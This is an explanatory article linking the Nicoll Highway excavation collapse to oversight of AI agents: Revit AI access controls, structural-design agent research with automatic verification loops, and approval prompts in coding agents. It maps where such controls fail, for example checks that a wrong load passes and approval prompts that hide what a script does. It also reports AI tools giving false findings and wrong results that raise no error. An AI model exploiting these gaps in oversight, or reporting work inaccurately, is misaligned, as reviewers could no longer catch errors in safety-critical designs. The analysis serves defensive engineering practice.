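At about 8 am on 20 April, staff saw walers buckling at level 9. A connection there failed soon after 9 am, about 12 metres from the measured line of struts. Workers tried to strengthen the walers with concrete. The site engineer checked the monitoring system and was reassured to find strut forces below the alarm levels, although low forces were part of the problem.

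For six hours, people heard loud "thung" sounds from the steelwork. At 1 pm, a reading showed that the south wall had moved more than 400 millimetres. Until about 3 pm, the struts at level 8 carried the load that level 9 could no longer take. Then a waler at level 8 buckled too. Workers evacuated the trench only after that, and it collapsed about half an hour later. The foreman Heng Yeow Pheow, whose body rescuers never found, pulled eight of his workers to safety, according to SG101's *Nicoll Highway Collapse*, a government history page.

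Six hours was probably too little time to redesign the support of a 30-metre trench, but it was plenty of time to evacuate the workers. A site therefore needs one limit that is reached early enough for repairs and another that requires everyone to evacuate. Inspectors from the Ministry of Manpower later found that LTA sites had evacuation plans and held drills, but had no clear guidelines on which situations required immediate evacuation.

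### Why nobody stopped the work

Large movements had become normal on this contract. An engineer at a later British meeting on the collapse said that about 70% of the 31 inclinometers along the route had exceeded their predicted values. According to a letter published by World Construction Network, the ground had moved 200 to 400 millimetres elsewhere on the contract and crews had still finished the work safely. The letter also argues that the strut readings, taken at face value, gave no early warning that the connection would fail.

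David Hight, the contractor's expert, argued that the design errors did not make the collapse inevitable. In his view, the loads had not risen significantly since the crew dug past level 9, so something else must have set off the failure, possibly vertical movement between the walls and the posts that supported the struts.

This helps explain why experienced people carried on, but it does not justify their decision. When about 22 of 31 instruments exceed the prediction, the most likely explanation is that the prediction is wrong, as the professor had said. Hight may be right about what set off the collapse, and if so, nobody could have predicted the hour from the readings. But the connections were visibly failing, and that was reason enough for the site's managers to clear the trench.

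The contractor and the LTA had reasons to keep going. Endicott writes that the contractor was trying to do two months' work in one to meet a handover date. The same contractor had designed the supports and hired the firms that monitored them. The LTA could have stopped the work, but it was the project's owner as well as its supervisor, and had its own building control unit. The project director was also the qualified person responsible for supervising the work, so he would have had to halt a project he was responsible for delivering. An engineer who approves an AI agent's actions while rushing to meet a deadline has a similar conflict.

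The committee mainly blamed the contractor, but called the failure to stop work "clearly a failing of the entire LTA C824 team" (C824 was the contract number). It said that a stop-work order must be a realistic option. The factory inspectorate issued one during the rescue.

### The reforms, and a project where the method worked

The committee recommended prosecuting Nishimatsu, three of its managers and an LTA engineer. The maximum fine for each of the company's offences was S$200,000, far less than the cost of abandoning a tunnel and a station.

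Singapore's building regulator also ordered an immediate check of every use of PLAXIS, and the LTA appointed independent engineers to check the design of its temporary works. The contractor's lawyer had called the lack of such a check "a glaring omission of the system", according to ENR. Temporary works now need the same safety factors as permanent ones, and Ng reports that builders must get official approval of the design before work starts. Tunnels and Tunnelling's *Inquiry blasts lax site and design* adds that the government issued interim guidance while it prepared a code for deep excavations.

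These measures are prior constraints and independent reviews, so part of the response to the failed monitoring was to rely less on monitoring. An independent reviewer can find a mistake like the use of Method A before digging starts, whereas instruments can detect it only after the wall has started to move too far.

Other reforms dealt with the monitoring. The LTA now hires the monitoring firms directly, so they no longer work for the contractor whose design they are testing. Engineers set separate limits for each stage of digging, and site staff must immediately report readings above a trigger level to a committee that includes senior staff. The LTA closed its own building control office and handed the job to the national regulator. It also began to approve each stage before the contractor could dig deeper, which gives someone outside the contractor a regular chance to stop the digging.

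Endicott judged the results mixed. Procedures were stricter, but engineers still misunderstood their software. In one dispute, a designer had misread the output of a complex analysis, and nobody noticed until outside experts explained the mistake several years later. In September 2007 a trench of similar depth, with a similar weakness in its connections, collapsed in another city. These are individual cases, and the cause of the 2007 collapse was never fully established, so they don't show whether the reforms made such failures rarer in Singapore.

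Peck's lecture describes the excavation for the Harris Trust building in Chicago, where the method worked. The contractor used lighter struts than the standard calculation called for, on condition that engineers measured the force in every strut during the digging. If a strut carried too much, the crew would immediately add another from a supply kept ready. This response needed no new analysis or argument about the limit, and the crew had to add very few struts.

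## AI assistants in Revit: what they may read and change

Before Peck's crew in Chicago started digging, they knew how much force on a strut would require adding another. A design firm that connects AI to its models must also decide in advance what the AI may read, what it may change and how anyone would notice a mistake. These decisions became urgent in 2026 for firms that use Revit, Autodesk's popular BIM program. In April, Autodesk's official connection for outside AI programs could only read a Revit model, but by September Revit's own AI assistant could build and run scripts.

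### From a typed request to a changed model

Revit has a programming interface, a set of functions through which other software can read and change a Revit model. A language model does not automatically know how to call these functions. Architosh's *Autodesk Revit 2027 big new AI and graphics changes* (2026) explains that an MCP server solves this by giving the AI a list of what the program can do.

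If an engineer asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which beams are on level 2, Claude picks a search tool from that list. The server passes the call to Revit's programming interface, and Claude uses the result to write an answer or call another tool. A request to change a beam is handled the same way if the server has a tool for it.

*Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server* (Brumm, 2026), dated 17 June, describes seven tools in Autodesk's official server. One lists the open projects, another searches the model, and a third fetches details of the objects found. Three more select objects, zoom in on them and open views on the user's screen. The last exports drawings as images or PDFs, and schedules as data files.

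None of these tools can change the design. This is a strong prior constraint, because the AI can't call a tool that the server doesn't have. But the constraint applies only to that server. Brumm suggests running that server alongside other Revit servers, including ones built by users, and Claude could then read the design through one server and change it through another. A firm that wants read-only access has to check every server connected to the AI.

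Even an AI that can only read a model may give wrong answers that people act on. For the second *Revit 2027* article on BIMsmith, a building-products website, testers connected Claude to a model of a classroom building and asked about code violations. Claude reported that all five stairs had flights of 26 steps, more than the code allows. A tester replied that the stairs had landings. Claude searched the model again, found two runs of 13 steps in each stair, and withdrew the finding. Readers doubted that the testers had used Autodesk's own server, so the episode is better evidence about Claude than about the server.

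Correcting this false alarm took one sentence. A missed violation would be more dangerous, because the reader would have no reason to object to the report. In another of these tests, Claude put its findings on escape routes into a Word document that BIMsmith considered ready to share with a client or a reviewing authority.

### What the AI could edit, and when

Autodesk offers two ways for AI to work with Revit, and people describing them often mix them up. The Autodesk Assistant is a chat panel inside Revit. The public MCP server is a separate download that connects Revit to outside AI programs.

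The Assistant could make some edits from the start. Autodesk was recruiting testers in December 2025 through *Shaping the Future of Your Agentic AI Partner*, and released a preview with Revit 2027 the following April. Autodesk's *What's New in Revit 2027* (2026) offers "no commitments or warranties" for the preview. On 22 April, Autodesk listed "direct element control and modification" among the supported workflows, along with managing rooms, sheets and schedules.

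The separate server started with read-only tools, according to a description by Brumm that BIM Chapters (2026), a blog about Revit, quoted on 9 April. A week later, Autodesk (2026) announced that the Revit server could "access and inspect model data", while the one for Fusion, its program for designing manufactured products, could already create and modify geometry. Brumm wrote in June that tools for changing Revit models would come in a separate write server. CAD Forum's *Revit 2027 MCP Server* (2026), a download listing dated 10 September, has "Read/Write/Experimental" in its title. This suggests that write access had arrived within three months, although the listing doesn't describe what the tools do.

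Testers disagree about whether the Assistant can change what is already in a model. In *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, architectural designer Chun-Lin Peng found that it could create schedules and tag rooms but could not change anything already in the model, or even rename a schedule it had just created. But BIMsmith's *Revit 2027* reports that when asked to translate the names of 16 existing rooms into Spanish, the Assistant changed all of them. *Take your Revit projects to the next level*, by ARKANCE, which sells Autodesk software, describes it renumbering 98 rooms.

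Peng and BIMsmith both tested Revit 2027 without naming the update they used, so a difference in version may explain part of the conflict. Another likely explanation is the difference between parameters and geometry. A parameter is a value stored in a field, such as a room's name, while the position of a wall is geometry. Autodesk's help page *Revit Public MCP Server (Tech Preview)* lists bulk edits of parameters among the things the Assistant's tools can do, although it calls those tools by the separate server's name. BIMsmith still had to create new elements by hand. Pierson (2026) reports in *Dynamo 4.2 in Revit 2027.3* that, by 15 September, the Assistant in Revit 2027.3 described itself as able to create and modify elements.

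For structural safety, the ability to edit parameters may matter more than the ability to draw walls. A floor load is a single number in one field, so an assistant that can edit that field can make a beam too weak even if it cannot move a wall.

### Scripts widen the access

Revit 2027.3 also connected the Assistant to Dynamo, a visual programming tool that comes with Revit. Users build a script, called a graph, by connecting boxes that each do one step. One box might collect all the walls in a model, and the next might change their fire rating. On Dynamo's own blog, Pierson shows the Assistant choosing the boxes, connecting them, setting their values and running the graph. One of its graphs collected 1,241 walls. The Assistant can also explain a graph that someone else wrote, which could help a reviewer who doesn't read scripts.

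Pierson presents Dynamo as a way to do things that the Assistant's other tools cannot. A short list of narrow tools, such as one that only renames rooms, limits what the Assistant can do. Dynamo weakens that limit because it can do whatever its scripts can do. In Pierson's first example, Dynamo was set to run automatically, so the result appeared as soon as the Assistant had connected the boxes, before anyone could read the script. That hardly matters for the cube in the example, but it would matter for a script that rewrites the loads on sixty beams.

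In October, AEC Magazine reported that BIMlogiq had expanded a system of several AI agents for Revit whose work includes rebar, the steel bars in reinforced concrete. The same month, Pirros added AI checks of whole Revit projects against codes and standards. *Autodesk Wraps Revit Cloud Migration in MCP Without Writing a New App* (2026) reports that in November Autodesk published a way for AI assistants to move shared Revit models to the cloud, after a customer raised the problem. A team needs to know which copy of a model is current after a move, even though the move does not change the design.

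### Peng's test of full write access

To find out what an AI could do without the official limits, Peng connected Claude to Revit through MCP and pyRevit, an open-source tool that runs Python scripts inside Revit. Claude could then do anything to a model that a script or add-in can. Some of the setup required programming, but Claude wrote the guide for connecting it to Revit and could carry out steps itself once it had access to the files.

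Claude succeeded at simple, repetitive modelling. It made walls, windows, floor types and plans from ordinary instructions. It did best with ceilings. When told to create one for every room on a level, it did so quickly and correctly, and Peng judged this faster than working by hand when there were several rooms. Peng was still measuring time and cost and gave no figures, so the time saving is an impression.

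Claude did badly on stairs because the height of each step, the number of steps and the size of the landing all have to fit together, and it could get one right without getting them all right. Peng also gave Claude drawings of the Farnsworth House, a small glass house by Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, and asked for a model. The result was recognisable but needed too many corrections to be usable.

Both problems eased when Peng divided the work. For the house, Claude did better when it started with the grid and floor levels and worked outwards. For stairs, Peng began training it on small reusable instructions, called skills, one for each part of the job.

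This was one designer's trial, with no count of attempts or errors, and it did not include structural design. Its failures were also easy to see, because anyone who knows the Farnsworth House can tell when a model of it looks wrong. An error in a beam's design load would be harder to see, because a beam designed for 20 kilonewtons per metre looks much like one designed for 30.

### What each control can show

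Suppose an AI changes the load on the hypothetical floor beam from 30 to 20. Revit and its add-ins offer several ways to prevent, notice or reverse the change.

| Control | What it shows or does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only server | Rules out that server as the source of the change | Whether another server made the change, or a person acting on the AI's answer |
| Tool calls on screen | Show which function is running | Whether the value is right |
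| "AI" label in the Undo menu | Shows that the change came through an MCP tool, and lets the user reverse it | Which changes need reversing |
| Version history | Shows 30 in the old file and 20 in the new one | Whether a person or the AI changed it, and which number is right |
| Revit journal | Shows when a tool started, whether it finished and any errors | Why the AI chose 20 |
| Chat history | Shows what the user asked and what the AI answered | Whether the answer matches what the tools did |

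Autodesk added several of these controls during the year. The June update added the "AI" label, a Stop button and a journal entry for every MCP tool (Escalante, *What's New in Revit 2027.1*, 2026). The journal is a text file in which Revit records a session. The July update added times to the Assistant's replies (Autodesk, *What's New in Revit 2027.2*, 2026), so a reviewer can match a reply to a journal entry. If the engineer uses Claude through the separate server instead, the conversation is in another company's program.

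Escalante calls the Assistant's activity "fully traceable", but this is true only in a limited sense. The journal entries record start times, completion and errors, and an entry without an error means only that Revit carried out the instruction. A reviewer who compares two versions of the file and then checks the journal can probably work out that an AI tool changed the load. To find out where the 20 came from, the reviewer needs the chat, and sometimes the document that the AI read. A firm that uses Dynamo should also keep the script, because the entry shows that a script ran but not what it did. Some firms must also keep records by law, but this does not make the records more informative.

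Undo works best for mistakes that someone notices quickly. NuGet's *Bimwright.Rvt.Server 0.3.0* page describes a community-built server that treats a whole batch of commands as one undo step and cancels the batch if any command fails. This prevents a model from ending up half changed, but it does not catch a wrong load, because sixty commands that each enter a wrong value of 20 all succeed. If 59 of the changes are right and one is wrong, undoing the batch also removes the 59 correct ones. Revit's undo list disappears when the user closes the file, and after that the firm needs an earlier version of the file.

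The Stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In one BIMsmith test, the Assistant performed nine operations in under 30 seconds, creating three sheets, placing a drawing on each and renaming them. At about three seconds per operation, a person can stop a run that is clearly going wrong but can hardly check each value.

A preview gives the user more time. When BIMsmith asked for a colour scheme, the Assistant explained that it could colour the rooms but could not create Revit's official legend. It offered two options and waited for an answer before starting. This helps the user understand the plan, but not the individual values.

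### Day's case against delegation on today's platforms

Martyn Day thinks BIM programs need much more than these controls. In *Agentic BIM's missing infrastructure*, Day argues that firms cannot safely delegate design decisions to AI on current platforms, and that vendors cannot fix this with an add-on.

Day distinguishes assistance from delegation. When an AI proposes an apartment layout and an architect checks it, the architect still makes the decision. Under delegation, the AI would make the decision and would have to prove that the layout meets the planning, fire and structural requirements all at once. Current platforms can detect that a duct runs through a beam, but they cannot show whether an AI applied the right code requirement. They also have no way to let an AI act freely on routine work while requiring approval for unusual cases. Day thinks MCP does not help with this, because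 it carries instructions to a program without establishing who is accountable for them.

Day notes that the draft revision of ISO 19650-1, the international standard for managing BIM information, does not mention AI agents. The draft went out for consultation in March 2026.

Day also worries about many firms depending on the same AI. Autodesk Assistant, Bentley Copilot and Trimble's Agent Studio use conventional programs for the engineering calculations and a language model to interpret requests and explain results. Few vendors disclose which language model they use. If two vendors use the same model, the same misreading of a fire rule could appear in both products. Day thinks Bentley comes closest to recognising the need for proof when it talks of "trustworthy AI", but asks whether this will lead to audit records and outside checks or remain marketing. Snaptrude, a smaller company, launched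 an agent in October that covers work from concept design to construction documents, so one AI's misunderstanding could pass through several stages of a project.

### The delegation paper

Day's argument draws on *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI agents in general. It defines delegation as dividing up work and also transferring authority and responsibility, setting clear roles and limits, and establishing why the parties should trust each other. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it on real projects.

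Its most useful idea for design firms is "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps dividing the task until each part can be verified with an available check. *DelegateEval* (2026) takes up the idea and concludes that whoever divides a task must consider in advance how to show that each part is complete.

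The earlier instruction to resize the level 2 beams for a new floor load is hard to check as a single task, but it divides into five parts.

| Part of the task | Possible check |
|---|---|
| List the beams on level 2 | Compare the list with the framing plan |
| Decide the load for each room | An engineer works it out from the room's purpose |
| Enter the loads in the model | A program compares each entry with the agreed loads |
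| Calculate the forces | Use wL²/8 for the simple beams |
| Choose the steel sections | Compare each beam's strength with its calculated force |

Four of the parts are easy to check, and a conventional program could do most of the checks. Deciding the load takes judgement, and the 20 could replace the 30 at that step. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by having the delegator assign some parts to people. Peng also divided stairs into smaller jobs, but to help the AI complete them. A firm that wants safe results should divide the work at points where someone can check it, even if the AI could do the whole job in one go.

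The paper recommends agreeing before the work starts on how the agent will be monitored, including how often it reports and who inspects the data. It also warns that people check poorly when they have to verify long records of an AI's reasoning and keep switching between tasks. It allows that the full procedure may not be worth the effort for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, an exception that would cover the invented door labels.

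### Does Revit need to support delegation?

The paper supports Day's position less than Day suggests. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions than for reversible ones. In building design, release for construction is the step that is hard to undo, and a firm can leave that step to a person without rebuilding its BIM program.

Day also says that where safety is at stake, people must see how the AI reached its answer as well as check the outcome. Seeing the process helps a reviewer find out where a load came from. But on Sleipner A, reviewers examined the process and accepted the faulty mesh, while a simple calculation to check the outcome would have exposed the error. Day also proposes proofs, but a proof that a beam satisfies its design load doesn't show that the load is right.

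Day is right about graduated authority. A firm may want an AI to rename rooms freely, ask before changing a partition and never alter a floor load. The read and write servers Brumm describes do not make these distinctions. According to Autodesk's current product page, the Assistant works within the user's own access, which limits what it can reach but gives it as much access as the engineer has. BIMsmith found the Assistant switched on by default, and Autodesk says there is no general setting to turn it off, although some features have their own controls.

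Judging by its releases, Autodesk would answer Day by letting the AI read first, adding writing in stages and keeping the professional responsible throughout. Brumm says that Autodesk wanted queries to be fast and accurate before it added more capabilities, and that it planned a separate write server so users could control what the AI may do. On the product page, Autodesk says that customers remain responsible for "review, approval, and final decisions". This fits the US rule of responsible charge and means nobody has to transfer authority to the AI in Day's sense.

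The staged approach is sensible, but Autodesk has a commercial interest in reaching the next stage, and Brumm gives no accuracy figure that the reading tools had to meet before then. Accuracy in reading a Revit model is also weak evidence of accuracy in changing it. An AI that finds all the beams on a floor may still enter the wrong load for them. If only the customer is responsible for mistakes, the vendor has less reason to prevent them, as De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts where buyers can't see how accurate a tool is. Publishing error rates for each kind of edit would help firms decide which edits to allow.

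MCP is an open standard, so a firm can set finer limits than Autodesk offers by writing a small server with one tool that renames rooms and another that reads floor loads. It can run this alongside Autodesk's read-only server and leave out the write server, Dynamo and any community tool that runs scripts. An engineer using an outside AI program could then let it rename rooms but would still have to enter every load personally. The built-in Assistant would need separate limits because it has its own tools for changing the model.

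## AI agents for structural design: checks built into the loop

An AI that is limited in what it may change in a design model can still make wrong changes. Several research groups have built systems that check for such errors automatically. An engineer describes a structure in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a structural model. A solver computes the forces and movements, and another program compares them with the limits in a building code. If the design fails, that program sends the failures back to the language model, which tries again.

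This is live monitoring by a program instead of a person. It can be much stricter than a review by a second AI, because the language model's wording can't change what the solver calculates.

### Three layers of checks

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for structural design that checks the solver, the structural model and the finished design separately.

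The solver passed all ten of its standard test problems, two for each of five types of structure: beams resting on a support at each end, cantilevers, beams that run over several supports, trusses and frames. Its answer must be within 1% of the textbook formula for the simplest beams, and within 2% or 3% of a separate model in ANSYS, a commercial finite element program, for most of the others. The solver must pass all ten again whenever someone changes its code.

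A program first confirms that the structural model has nodes (the points where members meet), supports and loads. The system then draws a preview showing the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm it before the solver runs. Luo and colleagues included this step to catch misreadings, such as confusing one span with the total length or getting the direction of a load wrong.

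The last layer compares the solver's results with the design code. A beam resting on two supports, for example, may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span. If it sags too far, the language model receives the size of the excess and an instruction to deepen the beam or use a stronger material. The model can revise the design up to ten times. Once a design passes, the system scores it for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the language model proposes three variations and the system picks the best.

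### What the 98.6% measures

Luo and colleagues tried the system on 44 cases, mostly with the language model DeepSeek V4. For comparison, they tested a single prompt, one agent with all the tools, and the full team of five agents without the repair loop. All three produced designs that met the code in 56.8% of runs. With the loop, the system did so in 98.6% of 440 runs.

The average combines very different results for different types of structure. Without the loop, the full team's designs passed for all 20 of the simplest beams and cantilevers and five of the nine beams over several supports, but for none of the six trusses or nine frames. With the loop, all runs passed except about six, all of them frames. Those runs failed because of how the columns and beams were arranged, and the loop could only resize them. The system marked these designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer,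 as a design office would want.

The comparison suggests that solver feedback improved the results, since adding more agents without it did not help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also met the code in all 15 of its runs, although these covered only five cases.

But "met the code" means that the system's own checker found no violations, and the same checker had guided the repairs. The result shows that a language model can usually fix the violations a checker reports. None of the reported measures compares the load in the structural model with the load in the request. A user might notice a difference in the preview, but Luo and colleagues scripted the user's responses in the main tests, so nobody was looking for mistakes. They also tested 33 awkward requests, including vague, contradictory and incomplete ones, and the system handled them all after some fixes. Those tests show that the system asks for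 help when a request is unclear, but they don't cover cases where it misreads a clear one.

The loop also reduced material use by about 5.8%, and the average of the designs' lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Using less material is sensible if the loads are right, but it removes some of the spare strength that might have saved the structure if they are wrong.

### Whole buildings, and an AI as the judge

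*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole buildings. A language model chooses between distinct options, such as adding a concrete core or changing the system that resists sideways forces. A conventional search then looks for the smallest column that works among 45 sizes between 0.3 and 2.5 metres, halving the remaining range with each simulation. The system accepts a design only if it passes a physics simulation.

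To test how much that last rule matters, Jiang and colleagues had a language model, instead of the simulation, decide whether to accept each design, and kept everything else the same. The model saw the brief, the code limits and the design, but not the simulation results. It accepted designs in 49% of runs, but the simulation confirmed them in only 21% of runs, so 58% of the accepted designs broke the rules. With a stronger model, the figure was 57%. This is good evidence against replacing the simulation with an AI, but because neither model saw the simulation results, the experiment doesn't show how well an AI would judge a design after reading them.

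The benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, and the main scores come from 130 that needed a layout change, each attempted three times. The system passed the checks inside its loop in 77% to 91% of attempts, depending on which of four language models it used. General coding agents using the same models and simulator varied much more. Codex, for example, passed 83% with GLM 5.2 Fast and 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

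An agent that works until a set of checks passes can still break rules left out of the set. Jiang and colleagues showed this by applying checks that the system had not seen: recorded earthquakes, wind records and a rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. Only 24% to 36% of attempts passed everything. The beam rule caused much of the drop, because the search had often chosen thick columns, which shorten the clear span and, in the building template, also make the beams deeper. When the researchers put the beam rule inside the loop, one model's pass rate on the original checks fell from 91% to 62%, but the share of its attempts that passed everything rose from 36% to 45%.

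Some of the benchmark's tasks start from a sketch or photograph that the language model has to interpret, but the simulation always uses the true shape of the building. This lets researchers separate design mistakes from mistakes in reading the image. A design office has no separate record of the true shape, so its software would test the design against what the AI inferred, even if that was wrong.

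### Building the solver's model

Another group of systems only analyses structures that someone has already designed. Studies of these systems are a better test of how well the AI reads its input, because the researchers compare each result with a reference solution and count a wrong load as an error.

In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one set of agents works out a frame's geometry, supports and loads and stores them in a shared data file. Other agents translate the file into input for three structural programs. In ten trials on each of 20 flat frames, the results were right 98% of the time in OpenSees, 100% in SAP2000 and 99% in ETABS.

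GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, asked to write the whole input in one go, scored 0% on SAP2000 and ETABS. These scores are weak evidence that they misunderstood the structures. SAP2000 can reject a file because a table is named "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS", and the specialised agents had the syntax rules in their instructions. In OpenSees, which is open-source, Gemini-3-Pro scored 79% and GPT-5.2 18%. GPT-5.2's OpenSees result is more worrying for safety, because 51% of its scripts ran and most of those gave wrong answers without any error message.

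In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) moved on to ten three-dimensional frames of up to seven storeys. They counted a trial as accurate only if every result they monitored was within 1% of the result from a model they had built by hand, and average accuracy was 90%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0% when they had to write the SAP2000 file in one go, again partly because of syntax errors.

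The remaining failures were mostly members with the wrong cross-section and loads that the agents had left out or invented. The system's automatic checks look for geometric errors (duplicate nodes, beams with unconnected ends and misaligned columns) but don't cover cross-sections or loads. An earlier version for flat frames, which Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, likewise had checkpoints for planning and geometry but none for loads. In *VFEAgent* (2026), two general models, Qwen-3-Max and Grok-4, also had trouble with loads, each scoring 0.37, compared with 0.69 for boundary conditions such as supports.

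| System | Tasks | Language models | Test of correctness | Result | Main gap from a real project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 44 beams, trusses and small frames | DeepSeek V4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five cases | No violations in the system's own code check | 98.6% | Flat structures; loop changes member sizes, not layout |
| Jiang and colleagues | 130 whole buildings | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM 5.2 Fast, Kimi K3 | Simulation, then unseen earthquake, wind and beam checks | 77–91% in the loop; 24–36% on everything | Outline designs; few rules on construction details |
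| Geng and colleagues, 3D frames | 10 frames | GPT-OSS 120B, Llama-3.3 70B | Within 1% of hand-built models | 90% | Analysis only; the same loads in every frame |
| Geng and colleagues, three programs | 20 flat frames | GPT-OSS 120B, Llama-3.3 70B | Agreement with a reference solution | 98–100% | Analysis only; a complete description in a fixed format |

The fixed format makes the design information much easier for an agent to read than it is in practice. In the 3D tests, one short text gave every dimension, support and load, and every floor carried 10 kilonewtons per square metre. On a real project, an agent might have to collect the same facts from drawings, a soil report and a client's emails, some of them out of date.

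### Grading the whole chain, from request to report

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) grades each step between the request and the report, because a final score doesn't show where an agent went wrong. The benchmark has 150 scenarios: 50 ordinary requests, 50 with missing, conflicting or otherwise difficult information, and 50 that start from an image or a CAD drawing. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check its scenario requires. One check compares the agent's structural model with a reference, member by member and load by load. A load may differ from the reference by up to 5%, so if the reference load is 20, 21 would pass and 2 would not.

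On the ordinary requests, nine language models made 1,350 attempts with only general structural instructions. They produced a structural model in 87% of attempts and an analysis in 63%, but the structural model matched the reference for the request in only 25%. At least 519 of the 856 analyses therefore used a structural model that didn't match. Specialised instructions and stricter checking raised the share of matching structural models to 84%, and 83% of attempts passed every check. Even then, at least 110 of 1,246 analyses, or about 9%, used a structural model that didn't match.

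Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because the comparison can reject a valid alternative model of the same structure. They still show that completing an analysis proves little about whether it is correct. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finite element code, also warns that a program can run and produce plausible output from the wrong computation.

Results also depended on the language model. With the full workflow, GLM-5.2 completed 97% of the ordinary requests, GPT-5.5 91%, Claude Opus 4.8 87% and MiniMax-M3 50%. The success rate was 47% when the agents had to read an image and 69% when they had to read a CAD file, but the two groups contained different structures. Only four scenarios required a report, so there is little evidence on the final step, reporting.

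Newer models would probably do better, so the zeros for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 should not be taken as the limit of current AI. *LMBuild* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on generating 3D structures and found them broadly similar on many measures. Its soundness measures include whether the parts connect, which is much easier to achieve than carrying a floor.

A firm can use a benchmark like Qin and colleagues' to measure how often an agent misreads requests, but not to catch a misreading in a new project. The benchmark requires a correct reference model, and a firm that already had one for the project would not need the agent.

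### A load of 2 instead of 20

Suppose a brief asks for a steel beam that spans 6 metres between two supports and carries 20 kilonewtons on every metre. The largest bending moment is

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kilonewton-metres.

The agent reads the load as 2 kilonewtons per metre, perhaps from a poor scan, and calculates a bending moment of 9 kilonewton-metres. It chooses a standard I-beam 160 millimetres deep. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the calculated sag is about 18 millimetres, within the limit of 24 (1/250 of the span), and the stress is low. But even in a strong common grade of steel, a beam this size would give way at about 44 kilonewton-metres, half the moment it has to resist under the real load.

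| Check | If the agent reads 20 | If the agent reads 2 | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the supports balance the load? | 60 + 60 = 120 kN | 6 + 6 = 12 kN | No |
| Does the solver agree with wL²/8? | 90 = 90 | 9 = 9 | No |
| Does the beam meet the code? | Yes, with a heavy beam | Yes, with a light beam | No |
| Does the load match the brief? | 20 = 20 | 2 is not 20 | Yes |
| Is the load typical? | Yes | Far too low | Yes |
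| Does an independent model agree? | 90 = 90 | 9 is not 90 | Yes, if its builder reads 20 |

A hand calculation would have exposed the error on Sleipner A, but it can't help here, because the wrong number is the load itself.

A repair loop would not help either. In Luo and colleagues' system, the solver tests would pass, the program would find a load on the beam and the code check would find no violations. The step that improves a passing design keeps the load fixed, so it could not change the 2 back to 20. It might even do harm, because if the agent started with a beam heavy enough for the real load, the economy score would count the extra steel as waste and could prompt the language model to reduce it. The user could catch the mistake only in the preview, by noticing that the picture shows a 2.

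The most direct remedy is to compare the model with the brief. A short conventional program can do this if both state the load in the same form, but often they don't. The brief might give a floor load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre and a beam spacing of 4 metres, which have to be multiplied to get the 20 kilonewtons per metre in the model. If the agent uses its own multiplication for both the model and the figure the program checks it against, the check will miss any mistake in that multiplication. The brief can also be wrong, in which case a model that matches it will pass the check with the same error.

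A check against typical values does not depend on the brief. The comparable beams in Luo and colleagues' tests carried between 15 and 40 kilonewtons per metre, so a program with that range would flag a load of 2. It would miss a wrong load within the range. It would also flag some light roof beams that do carry 2, so it works better as a warning than as a block.

An independent second model can catch both kinds of error, but only if a person or a separate agent builds it from the brief without seeing the first agent's file. Geng and colleagues suggest comparing results across OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS to gain confidence in an analysis. In their system, all three programs receive the same data file, so all three would return 9. Their agreement would show that the file was translated correctly, but not that the load was right.

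Even then, two AI systems may make the same mistake. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), a study of agents that build computer models of factories, found 30 models that ran properly but gave wrong answers. Half contained the same error about an operator's break, and both language models tested produced it. Checking that each model could be built and run caught none of the 30, while checks on how the models behaved flagged 16. Some models were internally consistent but used the wrong unit of time, so only comparing them with the specification could reveal the error.

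A structural model with a wrong load is just as consistent as one with the right load. A design that passes every automatic check in the loop meets the programmed rules for the loads, dimensions and supports in the model. Checking that those inputs describe the real building is a separate task, and usually a much smaller one. An input file for one of Geng and colleagues' 3D frames can run to more than a thousand lines, but its loads come from two numbers in the description: 10 kilonewtons per square metre on the floors and 50 kilonewtons of wind at each storey. An engineer can confirm those two numbers in a minute, and a program can check that the model applies them at every floor.

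## Approval prompts in coding agents: what people do when asked

An engineer can confirm two loads in a minute, but only if they appear on screen while the engineer is paying attention. AI agents often ask for approval one action at a time, and a long job can produce dozens of requests. Many programmers already work this way, and AI companies have published figures on how they respond to these requests.

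### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. If a programmer tells one to fix a bug, it might read and edit some files and then need to run a command. It displays the command and waits for the programmer to allow it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about similar ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes asking for approval as the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, both for running commands and for modifying files.

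The prompt shows the command but may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A request to run a Dynamo script in Revit would have the same weakness.

A restricted workspace, or sandbox, reduces the number of approval requests. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands there, and it asks only when it needs to go further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the workspace.

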